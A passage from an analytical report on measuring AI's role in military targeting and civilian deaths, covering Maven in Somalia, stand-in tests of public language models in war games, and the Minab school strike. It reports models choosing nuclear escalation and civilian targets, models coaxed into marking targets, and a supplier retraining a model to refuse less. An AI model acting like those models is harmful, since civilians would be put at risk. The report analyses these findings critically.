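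Reporting may have improved as well. Airwars launched its Somalia database in February 2020, when posts from 2019 were easier to find than posts from 2016. The military declared 47 strikes in 2018 and 63 in 2019, or 110 in all, so roughly 43 of the 153 alleged strikes probably come from local claims. A local journalist is more likely to report an undeclared strike if it killed someone, which would raise the share of known strikes with civilian harm. Later comparisons will lack Africa Command's casualty estimates, which it stopped publishing in 2025.

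Shabibi acknowledges the rule changes and other causes, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample of cases. The study is fairly good evidence that deaths rose, but very weak evidence that Maven was the reason. Looser rules would probably have produced an increase anyway, so the observed rise is only slightly more likely if Maven contributed than if it didn't.

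Airwars could improve the test by leaving out strikes from before the rule change. It could then compare strikes from April to November 2017, which took place under the looser rules but before Maven arrived, with strikes from the eight months after its arrival. Gopal proposed a similar comparison of strikes on eastern Mosul just before and just after the coalition widened the authority to call in aircraft. Both comparisons would involve few strikes, but they would remove the most obvious alternative explanation.

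A single case can sometimes link software to a death more closely than casualty totals can. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State's leader near Barisha in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Manson's account as retold by Shabibi. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor, Barakat, told NPR that they were farm labourers driving home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

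If Manson's account is right, the attack would probably not have happened without the software. But the software correctly detected a vehicle. If the men were labourers, the fatal mistake was to treat them as a threat, and nothing in the account suggests that this mistake came from Maven. A detector can therefore contribute to civilian deaths without misidentifying anything, and an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

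### The comparison a causal claim needs

To show that AI changed the outcome, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without it that were otherwise alike. The invented numbers in the table below show how comparing only the totals can mislead. Each cell gives the number of strikes that harmed civilians.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planned over several days | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
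| Urgent, planned within minutes | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All strikes | 10 of 100 (10%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

Overall, strikes with AI harm civilians two and a half times as often as strikes without it, but AI makes no difference among urgent strikes or among planned ones. The overall rates differ because the army used the software mainly for urgent strikes, which are more dangerous to civilians. If it had used the software mainly for planned strikes, comparing the overall rates would have made AI appear to protect civilians.

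The table doesn't rule out harm from the software, however. If commanders carried out more urgent strikes because AI found fleeting targets that nobody would otherwise have seen, the extra strikes would be an effect of AI, and comparing only strikes of the same type would hide it. Deaths per strike can show whether each attack became more dangerous, but if software doubles the number of attacks and the rate stays the same, twice as many people die. To measure AI's whole effect, researchers also need the total number of deaths and an estimate of how many strikes would have taken place without the software.

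The strike is a poor unit of measurement because strikes vary so much in size. The coalition counted one bomb on one vehicle as a strike, but it also counted dozens of bombs on a whole compound as a single strike. If an army began to group its attacks differently in the year it adopted AI, the rate per strike would change even if the bombing did not. The number of weapons released or separate places hit would be a more consistent denominator.

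Researchers would also need nearly 700 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of one in seven from one in five. The Somali study had 217 in total. The war in Iran involved many more, but Hudson writes in an opinion article that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes there, which would leave hardly any strikes without AI for comparison. Researchers would instead need to know what the software did in each case, so they could compare targets it proposed with those it only displayed.

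### Claims that AI protects civilians

Supporters of military AI make the opposite claim, that it reduces civilian harm, and this needs the same evidence. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Israeli army argues that its systems improve precision, according to Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*. Neither claim came with rates of civilian harm for similar strikes with and without AI.

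AI could plausibly reduce civilian harm from strikes. In more than half of the credible cases in the Pentagon's files, one or two civilians had entered the target area after the weapon was fired. Software that watched a wider area might have spotted some of them approaching. A faster system might also have reached the mortar near Qaiyara before the fighters moved it, or detected that it was gone. An article in Lawfare argues that the main cause of mistaken strikes is a flawed process for choosing targets, and that the US military already has tools with which AI could reduce civilian harm.

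Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who studied civilian deaths for the Joint Chiefs, told the Times that the military used its precise weapons to make attacks it would once have avoided, such as strikes in city streets. If AI has the same effect, the total number of deaths could rise even if each strike is safer than it would have been before.

A fall in deaths would be as hard to interpret as a rise. If Palantir had cited a drop in Somali deaths under Biden as proof that Maven worked, critics could have replied that the military was carrying out far fewer strikes. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm in Somalia, is sound. But the data doesn't show that AI failed to reduce harm, because the looser rules might have led to even more deaths without Maven.

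### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Researchers sometimes know that an operation used AI and that it killed a civilian, but can't connect the two. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to find threats. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), this was the first time the US military had publicly linked AI to individual strikes.

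One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. In late 2024 the military judged it "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians, according to Newswav's copy of an Independent article. In July 2025 the Pentagon confirmed one death but did not publish a name. Airwars traced the family and obtained a condolence letter that an Air Force general had sent them.

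Airwars and The Independent then asked whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". But the spokesperson also wrote that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

The two answers are consistent only if the investigators had no record that could have shown the use of AI. In that case, their finding of "no indication" is almost no evidence about whether AI was used, since they would have found none either way. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

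Moore's statement makes it more likely than not that software played some part in the strike that killed al-Rawi. If software helped find 85 of the slightly more than 85 targets, this one was almost certainly among them. But Moore did not give a number for each kind of assistance, and may have meant that software helped with only some of the 85. There is no public evidence about whether software selected the car. It is also unknown whether the car was a mistaken target, or whether the attackers chose it correctly and failed to notice a man standing beside it. It is therefore reasonable to say that al-Rawi was probably the first civilian whom the US has admitted killing in an AI-assisted strike, but the evidence falls well short of showing that AI killed him.

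### When insiders lack the records too

The reply about al-Rawi suggests that even a Pentagon statistician with every clearance could not compare strikes with and without AI, because there would be no record of which strikes used it.

Gaps in simpler records have already misled insiders. The analysts in Qatar told Khan and Gopal that the coalition was unlikely to have bombed Qaiyara's water plant, because the nearest strike in their log was 600 metres away. But the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. When reporters asked about the bombing of Basim Razzo's home in Mosul, which killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew, a press officer found "nothing in the historical log" for that date. The coalition had already reviewed the strike and judged the deaths credible, but had left them out of its public count because of what a spokesman called "an administrative oversight".

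The Pentagon has since reduced its ability to find such errors. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff and scrapped a database of records. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) found that the military had not accounted for dozens of people harmed in 2025, although its report for that year included the two large strikes in Yemen.

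Armed forces could keep better records without great expense. For each strike, they could log which software version proposed or detected the target, what a person added, and who approved it. They could publish some of this after a delay without revealing how the software works. The Dutch defence ministry has already released a database of every weapon its F-16s used against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

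In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's imagery programme, said the agency had created a standard notice for intelligence products generated by AI. If the notice stays attached when an image enters a target file, investigators can search for it. For any strike since that announcement, a researcher can ask Central Command whether the target file contains the notice, which is a much narrower question than whether AI caused a death.

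## Testing public models and datasets as stand-ins

In a stand-in test, outside researchers experiment on a public model or dataset to learn about a related military system that they cannot examine. They therefore don't always have to wait for an armed force to leave evidence behind.

Such tests are possible because armed forces now buy AI from companies that also sell to civilians. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* lists American examples up to July 2025. Scale AI, a Pentagon supplier, made Defense Llama by further training one of Meta's public language models for military planning. The company is also on the team behind Thunderforge, a project in which language models draft operational plans. Some military datasets and research papers are public too.

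### How to run a stand-in test

1. **Find the nearest public version.** Contracts and official statements can identify the company, the model and sometimes the version. The newest public model is the wrong choice if the armed force still runs an older one.
2. **Build realistic tasks.** Public doctrine and the laws of war describe what staff have to decide. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios that drew on published research about crises and arms control, and had military officers check some of them.
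3. **Repeat each run.** Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.
4. **Vary the wording and the conditions.** Reordering the options shouldn't change the answer. A deadline or a different country might.
5. **Give people the same task.** Otherwise nobody can tell whether the software does worse than the officers it advises.
6. **Report the spread.** Publish the range of answers, including refusals and failures, as well as the average.

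Researchers often skip step 5, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human answers for comparison. One exception is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues of a simulated crisis between the US and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

### War games played by language models

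The best-known war-game study is now mostly of historical interest, because its models are several generations old. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in 150 games. In each game, eight copies of one model each ran a nation for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. De-escalation scored −2, keeping the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear escalation 60.

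All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over a game. In games that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. The paper reports this as a 256% rise, but the final score is 256% of the first, so the rise is 156%.

The average score can also obscure the worst behaviour. Llama-2-Chat scored 4.44 in these games, compared with 9.78 for GPT-4, yet it took four nuclear actions in ten games while GPT-4 took none. Its score was lower because the score adds up actions, and Llama-2-Chat took only about a third as many as GPT-4. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar escalation in 12 newer models.

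*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* used 90 simulated air conflicts to examine which targets models choose. Llama 3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. The list of options may have encouraged this, because five of the 15 types of strike were on civilian places such as a hospital or a refugee camp. A real planning tool might never offer a refugee camp as a target. But the models could have chosen a military target every time, and even a single deliberate attack on a refugee camp is a war crime.

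Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of them the simulation had randomly made GPT-5.2's move more extreme to imitate an accident.

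GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, but Payne's deadline games also had different plots, so they don't isolate the effect of time. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, with four models and 80 games under each set of rules. War broke out in 65% of the ordinary games, in 42.5% when the players could communicate, and in all 80 when the game had a known length of ten rounds. In a known final round, a player can attack without risking later retaliation.

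The goals that researchers give a model may matter as much as the model itself. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The models resolved it peacefully, and did so again after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the researchers can't tell which difference from Payne's game was decisive.

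League and Dawson also cite Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. But in Payne's breakdown of nuclear thresholds, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts. Quoting the rates for each model is safer.

### The same model in three tests

The largest of these studies is by Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI. They asked eight models every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about crises, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Scale AI has a commercial interest in military AI, but the team published its questions and answers, so others can check the results.

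*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) placed nine models in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate, and told them that their leaders expected to win. This study and the other two all tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single question with five options | Under 2% of answers |
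| Payne | A crisis over many turns, with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | A crisis with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | The last round, with no risk of retaliation | 93–100% of answers |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because a model has many chances to launch in a long game but only one when it answers a question. A headline that reported any one of them as "GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use" would badly mislead readers.

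Touchent's study also shows the danger of choosing the wrong stand-in. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company, never launched. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a small experiment with a later generation, found that Claude Sonnet 5.5's decision to strike depended heavily on the nationality of the enemy civilians. Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

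### Rebuilding a detector from Chinese data

Researchers can also build a stand-in themselves from a leaked or forgotten dataset. In August 2023 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, found a Chinese dataset called Zhousidun on a website for sharing training images. Its name means "Zeus's shield", the colloquial Chinese term for the American Aegis naval combat system. The dataset contains 608 images, mostly of American destroyers, with boxes drawn around their radars and missile launchers.

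Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, trained a popular public object detector, YOLOv8, on 557 of 608 images and tested it on the other 51. It scored 0.926 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right objects and not marking wrong ones. The score fell to 0.45 when they tested the detector on computer-generated views of a destroyer at sea.

The score was only 0.34 when the ship was viewed from nearly overhead, as a satellite would see it. The detector's precision was 92%, and an official who quoted only that figure would make the detector sound excellent, but it found just 18% of the parts. If the images contained 100 radars and launchers, it would mark about 20 places, of which 18 would be correct, and miss the other 82 parts.

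Part of the drop may be due to the artificial images rather than the change of angle. A test on new photographs of real ships would help separate the two effects. Still, the study is good evidence that a model can score well on familiar pictures and perform poorly on others.

The test is much weaker evidence about the Chinese navy. The account that posted the dataset appeared to belong to ShanghaiTech University, but Gupta and colleagues could not tell whether the dataset's creator was an academic, a navy scientist or an undergraduate. They doubted that any military would field a detector this poor. They also argued, plausibly, that armed forces probably have no better algorithms than the public does. But a navy can take its own photographs of ships, and Gupta and colleagues thought even a small set of real images could greatly improve the detector.

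### What may differ in the military version

A military version can be safer or more dangerous than its public counterpart, and the same part of the system can increase or reduce the danger.

| Part | Could make it safer | Could make it more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Real sensor images of the right targets | Too few images of ordinary civilian life |
| Safeguards | Checks written around the laws of war | Fewer refusals of unlawful requests |
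| Connected tools | Lists of protected sites, fresh images | Old target files that the model treats as current |
| Interface | The original image and the source of each claim | Only a ranked list |
| Operators | Training in how the software fails | A habit of approving its proposals |
| Time pressure | Faster analysis, which leaves more time for review | Seconds to decide |

Safeguards vary widely even among public models. In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), the evaluation company Vals AI asked current models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. Terrill's *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026) reports that about half of the models identified targets at the first request. The models often marked civilians as targets. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets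 in Tests* (2026) reports that the company tested 14 models but did not assess their accuracy in real-world targeting. The test is therefore better evidence about safeguards than about how often such a model would pick the wrong target in a war.

Military buyers often want models that refuse fewer requests, and suppliers can agree different terms of use with them. EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for soldiers, put 221 questions written by US Army veterans to 31 public models. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models answered between 1.5% and 66.7% of the questions. EdgeRunner's own military model answered 3%, the same share as the public OpenAI model it was based on. The military model answered about 70% after the company changed it to refuse less.

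### Which results transfer

The EdgeRunner figures suggest that military training can remove traits the buyer dislikes but may leave alone those nobody tries to change, so a public model's refusals are a poor guide to how the military version will behave. Rivera and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear, compared with at most 0.21% for the other models. If a military version has weaker safety training, the public model's restraint may not carry over.

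Weaknesses that many models share are the most likely to carry over to military systems, especially if they are hard to fix. All eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested gave inconsistent answers about crises, so a military version of one of them probably does too, unless its supplier has fixed the problem. Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar images. The Zhousidun detector was much less accurate from new angles, and Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow, even though the two systems have different makers and purposes.

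Companies train their models on similar text with similar methods, so finding the same fault in eight models is weaker evidence than eight independent findings would be. But the similarity also makes the military version more likely to share the fault, because it usually comes from the same family of models.

Sensitivity to prompt wording transfers less predictably. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight of its models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion. But in the nuclear benchmark, sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear options for only three of eight models. A researcher can reasonably expect wording to affect a military model, but can't assume which words will.

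Results about particular countries are even less reliable. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. In a newer benchmark, they recommended nuclear options least often for the United States (10%) and most often for North Korea (31%). The two benchmarks used different questions, which may fully explain the difference.

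An exact error rate is the result least likely to carry over to the military system, because it depends on every part of the system and on the mix of cases it handles. A good result on a public stand-in is also weak evidence that the military version is safe, since old target files or a rushed operator could cause errors that never appeared in the test.

### The dispute over safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that commercial models fall short of the standards for other dangerous technology. They point out that safety engineers need a limit on acceptable harm, and then evidence that the system stays within it. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The Pentagon's own standard, MIL-STD-882, requires programmes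 to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the remaining risks. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of using words such as "safety" and "red-teaming" more loosely, without a limit that society has agreed on.

They also reject average human performance as the limit, because software fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a strong point, since one analyst's mistake may affect one file, while every headquarters using the same model could make the same mistake on the same day. Comparing models with people can still show whether the software improves on current practice, but not whether either is safe enough.

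The war games only partly support Khlaaf and West's argument. They reveal behaviour that a safety engineer would want explained, but they don't measure harm in real use, so they can't show that a military system exceeds a safety limit. The argument is strongest on the burden of proof. In safety engineering, the people who want to field a system have to show that its risks are acceptable, and the public has seen no such evidence for the language models connected to Maven.

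Defenders of commercial models can reply that the model is only one part of a supervised system and must be judged as part of it. Jensen and colleagues partly support this, since they expect that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the public version. They conclude that each such system needs independent, rigorous tests. Scale AI likewise argues in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should augment human judgment, not replace it.

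This reply is right about what to measure, but it means the safety case depends partly on the quality of supervision. If reviewers are rushed, as the Patriot crews were in 2003, they can approve many more of the same model's wrong targets.

Outside researchers could also use a stand-in to test human supervision. They could plant a known number of errors in a public model's proposals on invented cases, then ask retired officers to review them, giving some officers ten seconds per case and others ten minutes. The exact share of errors caught would not transfer to a real headquarters. But if the officers with ten seconds missed most of the errors, a promise that a human reviews every target would mean little unless the army also disclosed how long each review takes.

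## A worked case: the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon investigated the attack but had not published its findings by late September. Public knowledge of the attack comes from satellite images, video, leaks and interviews. Outside researchers took about ten days to work out from this evidence who had attacked the school, but they still don't know what part AI played.

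### The first ten days

Iran shut down the internet on the day of the attack and kept most foreign journalists out. According to AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026), the agency still could not reach the site on 9 March to verify what had happened. Some people claimed that Iran's own Revolutionary Guard had hit the school, but New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) rejected this claim on 2 March.

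Satellite images provided the first strong evidence. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported*, published on 4 March, used them to show that the attackers had also hit a clinic and other buildings in a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Three outside experts confirmed the strike points. Jeffrey Lewis, an imagery specialist at Middlebury College, saw "very precise targeting" of almost every building in the compound. Two days after the article appeared, the satellite company Planet began delaying the release of its images of the region.

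Older images showed that a wall had gone up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. Lewis suggested that military planners had never updated their record of the site. This was a good hypothesis, but the images fitted other explanations too, including that planners knew about the school and attacked anyway.

The images didn't show who carried out the strike. Lewis thought it was more likely American than Israeli, reasoning that American responsibility became more likely further south and west in Iran. But Minab is in the south-east, so the argument was fairly weak.

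A video posted on 8 March was much better evidence. In The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, eight munitions experts said it appeared to show a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships and submarines. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. The investigative group Bellingcat matched a video from an Iranian news agency to a construction site opposite the base, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026).

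Suppose a researcher put the odds of American responsibility at 2:1 before seeing the video, and that a genuine video of a Tomahawk is 50 times as likely if American forces attacked the compound as if someone else did. The odds then rise to 100:1, a probability of about 99%. However, the missile in the Post's video hit a building near the school. The conclusion that an American missile also hit the school depended on the satellite images, which suggested that all the damage came from one planned attack.

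By 9 March, a careful researcher could have concluded that the United States was very likely responsible for the strike and that an outdated target record was a plausible explanation. There was no public evidence about whether AI was used in choosing the building as a target.

Even the time of the attack was uncertain. The provincial governor put it at around 10.45am. A father, Abdollah Karyanipak, told The Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11.20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. He spoke in the presence of a media organisation with government ties, but had no obvious reason to invent the time. UN investigators later placed the attack between 10.30 and 11.30, which fits both accounts. Anyone matching the attack to an American strike log would therefore need to search the whole hour.

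### The preliminary American finding

On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault. The main finding, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), was that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then opened a formal investigation.

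A US official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed the broad finding to the Post. This was strong evidence because they were admitting a grave mistake by their own side while President Trump was publicly suggesting that Iran might be responsible. The newspapers may have shared some sources, so their reports aren't fully independent. Still, American responsibility was now close to certain, and outdated data was very likely a cause.

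The Post also learned that the school building was on an American target list, though its sources disagreed about why. One said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew only of an arms depot target in the same area.

Each potential target in the Defense Intelligence Agency's database has a number and one office responsible for keeping its record up to date. The Post's source thought the office responsible for the Minab record was probably either the agency itself or Central Command's intelligence staff. Intelligence officers are expected to check old data against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of the New York Times article. Researchers can therefore ask which office was responsible for this record and when someone last checked it.

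The same article reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data software were to blame, but this showed only that they thought the question worth asking.

### Semafor's case for human error

On 18 March Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued that intelligence staff had missed changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school. Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They described how the US handles a fixed target like the base:

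1. Analysts add it to a list that the military has built up over decades. Military lawyers examine the list.
2. In the 24 to 48 hours before an attack, people look at the target again.
3. If they notice something odd, they can ask for image-recognition software to compare old and new satellite pictures.

Nobody could tell Albergotti whether anyone had requested the third step for Minab. A reviewer who saw only the old information would have had little reason to request that step.

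The timing supports Albergotti's view that people made the original mistake. The building was part of the base until the mid-2010s, and the Pentagon started Maven in 2017. People therefore very likely labelled the site as military before Maven existed, and nobody corrected the label afterwards.

Albergotti's further claim, that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, is weaker. Software could have found the school if someone had given it recent images or let it search the internet, but software that reads an old record will repeat the old label. In Vals AI's tests of public models, AI also marked an Iranian school as a military target at least once. Human error doesn't rule out a role for AI either, because analysts could have mislabelled the building and Maven could then have ranked it for attack.

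Admiral Cooper of Central Command came close to accepting responsibility on 19 May, when he said that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the attack with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The New York Times had documented damage to 22 schools and 17 health facilities in Iran, and Cooper denied that American weapons were involved in any of these cases except Minab, according to Airwars. He would presumably have denied Minab too if the inquiry's findings had made that possible.

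### A missed note and ignored warnings

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a late-June Bloomberg report that an American analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

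A US official gave AP (2026) a similar account, published on 2 July. The official said that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the staff who developed targets did not know about it. The official may have been one of Bloomberg's sources, so AP's report adds only moderate support.

On 7 July CNN reported a different failure, citing three sources who said senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese summary for the Xinhua news agency, gives more detail. Both MIDB and MARS showed that staff had to update the information before using it. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. Many lower-priority records, including the one for Minab, were still out of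 date when the war began.

The two reports can both be true. Commanders never saw the analyst's note, which would have explained what was wrong with the record. They went ahead despite the warnings, which showed only that the record was old. If most Iranian targets carried the same warning, it gave commanders no particular reason to worry about Minab. Researchers could ask the Pentagon how many of the targets struck on the first day had one.

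Old imagery may not explain the error either. The Decoder cites the New York Times as reporting that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But a 2018 satellite image already showed a football pitch, brightly painted walls and playground markings. If these dates are right, the imagery was recent enough to show the school, and either nobody looked carefully or nobody corrected the official record.

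### What happened to the inquiry

CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. Staff completed the first two within a week and found that the US was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence.

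A US official told Cohen that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not happen at the same time, but another source said they could have. The missing review is therefore weak evidence of a cover-up, but without it there may be no second official account to compare with the first.

The investigator, a general from outside Central Command, submitted the findings in April. Central Command kept the report, and the US official said it needed further examination because the failures went back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered the demand from Congress on 13 July. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

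### The UN findings

In September a UN fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. Its investigators used satellite images, video, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. They also interviewed 73 people, but not all were witnesses to the strike, because the report also covers Iran's repression of protesters.

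The investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. YAC News quotes their conclusion that the school building was "the intended point of impact". They found that two missiles hit the building a short time apart, and that the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first.

This is strong evidence that the missiles did not go astray. It doesn't show that the planners knew the building was a school, because a missile aimed at a supposed naval facility would have hit the same spot. The legal finding doesn't depend on that knowledge, because attackers have to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The mission described the school as clearly identifiable, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

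The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In the replies quoted in AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, neither disputed a specific piece of evidence.

### How many people died

| Source | Deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, cited by Shalev | 156 | 120 |
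| Airwars, cited by AP | 157–168 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state media, cited by AP | 168 | Most of the dead |
| Iranian authorities, cited by Human Rights Watch | At least 175 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |

The Airwars range is the best supported, because Airwars staff spent months identifying 157 of the dead by name. The group's incident record, Airwars (2026), still gave a minimum of 157 in October. The highest figure, Cohen's 168 children and 14 adults, is probably a mistake, because other accounts of the state media's figures give 168 as the total for children and adults combined.

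The prosecutor's figure of 156 is also useful because Iran's government used the deaths for propaganda, which gave a local official little reason to report a lower number than state television. The prosecutor's categories, as Shalev lists them, add up to 155, but a difference of one is too small to matter. A researcher could reasonably report 156 to 168 deaths, including at least 120 children.

### What Bloomberg reported about Maven

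Bloomberg published a second investigation in September, citing officials involved in the unpublished inquiry. Later accounts of the investigation differ on the most important point, which is whether Maven recommended the school or failed to detect that the information was old. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. Despite its headline, it describes overreliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts.

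Erfan reports that staff used Maven to build and check target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Erfan does not report that Maven recommended the school as a target. Until the inquiry is public, a researcher should check any stronger claim against the wording of Bloomberg's report, not a headline about it.

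Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company also said there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers missed.

The update is weak evidence that Maven caused the strike, since a supplier would probably want to add such checks after a disaster whatever its cause. It is better evidence that the earlier version lacked these checks or performed them poorly. Outsiders can't tell how well the new checks work. Palantir could show this by running them on old target records with known errors and publishing the share of errors caught and the number of false alarms.

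#### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

According to Erfan, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have had 43 seconds for each, while ten people splitting the list would have had about seven minutes. Planners had prepared many targets earlier, so these figures aren't actual review times, but they show that a single official could not have meaningfully checked the whole list at the last minute.

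The cuts also stopped one Pentagon office from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, according to Wes Bryant, who used to work there. Bryant told AP that staff knew before the cuts that the lists were out of date. The original team might have missed the school too, although it would have had a better chance of finding it.

### Three questions about AI

Much of the public argument about Minab combines three separate questions. Evidence for one answer can be almost worthless for another.

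#### Did AI select the target?

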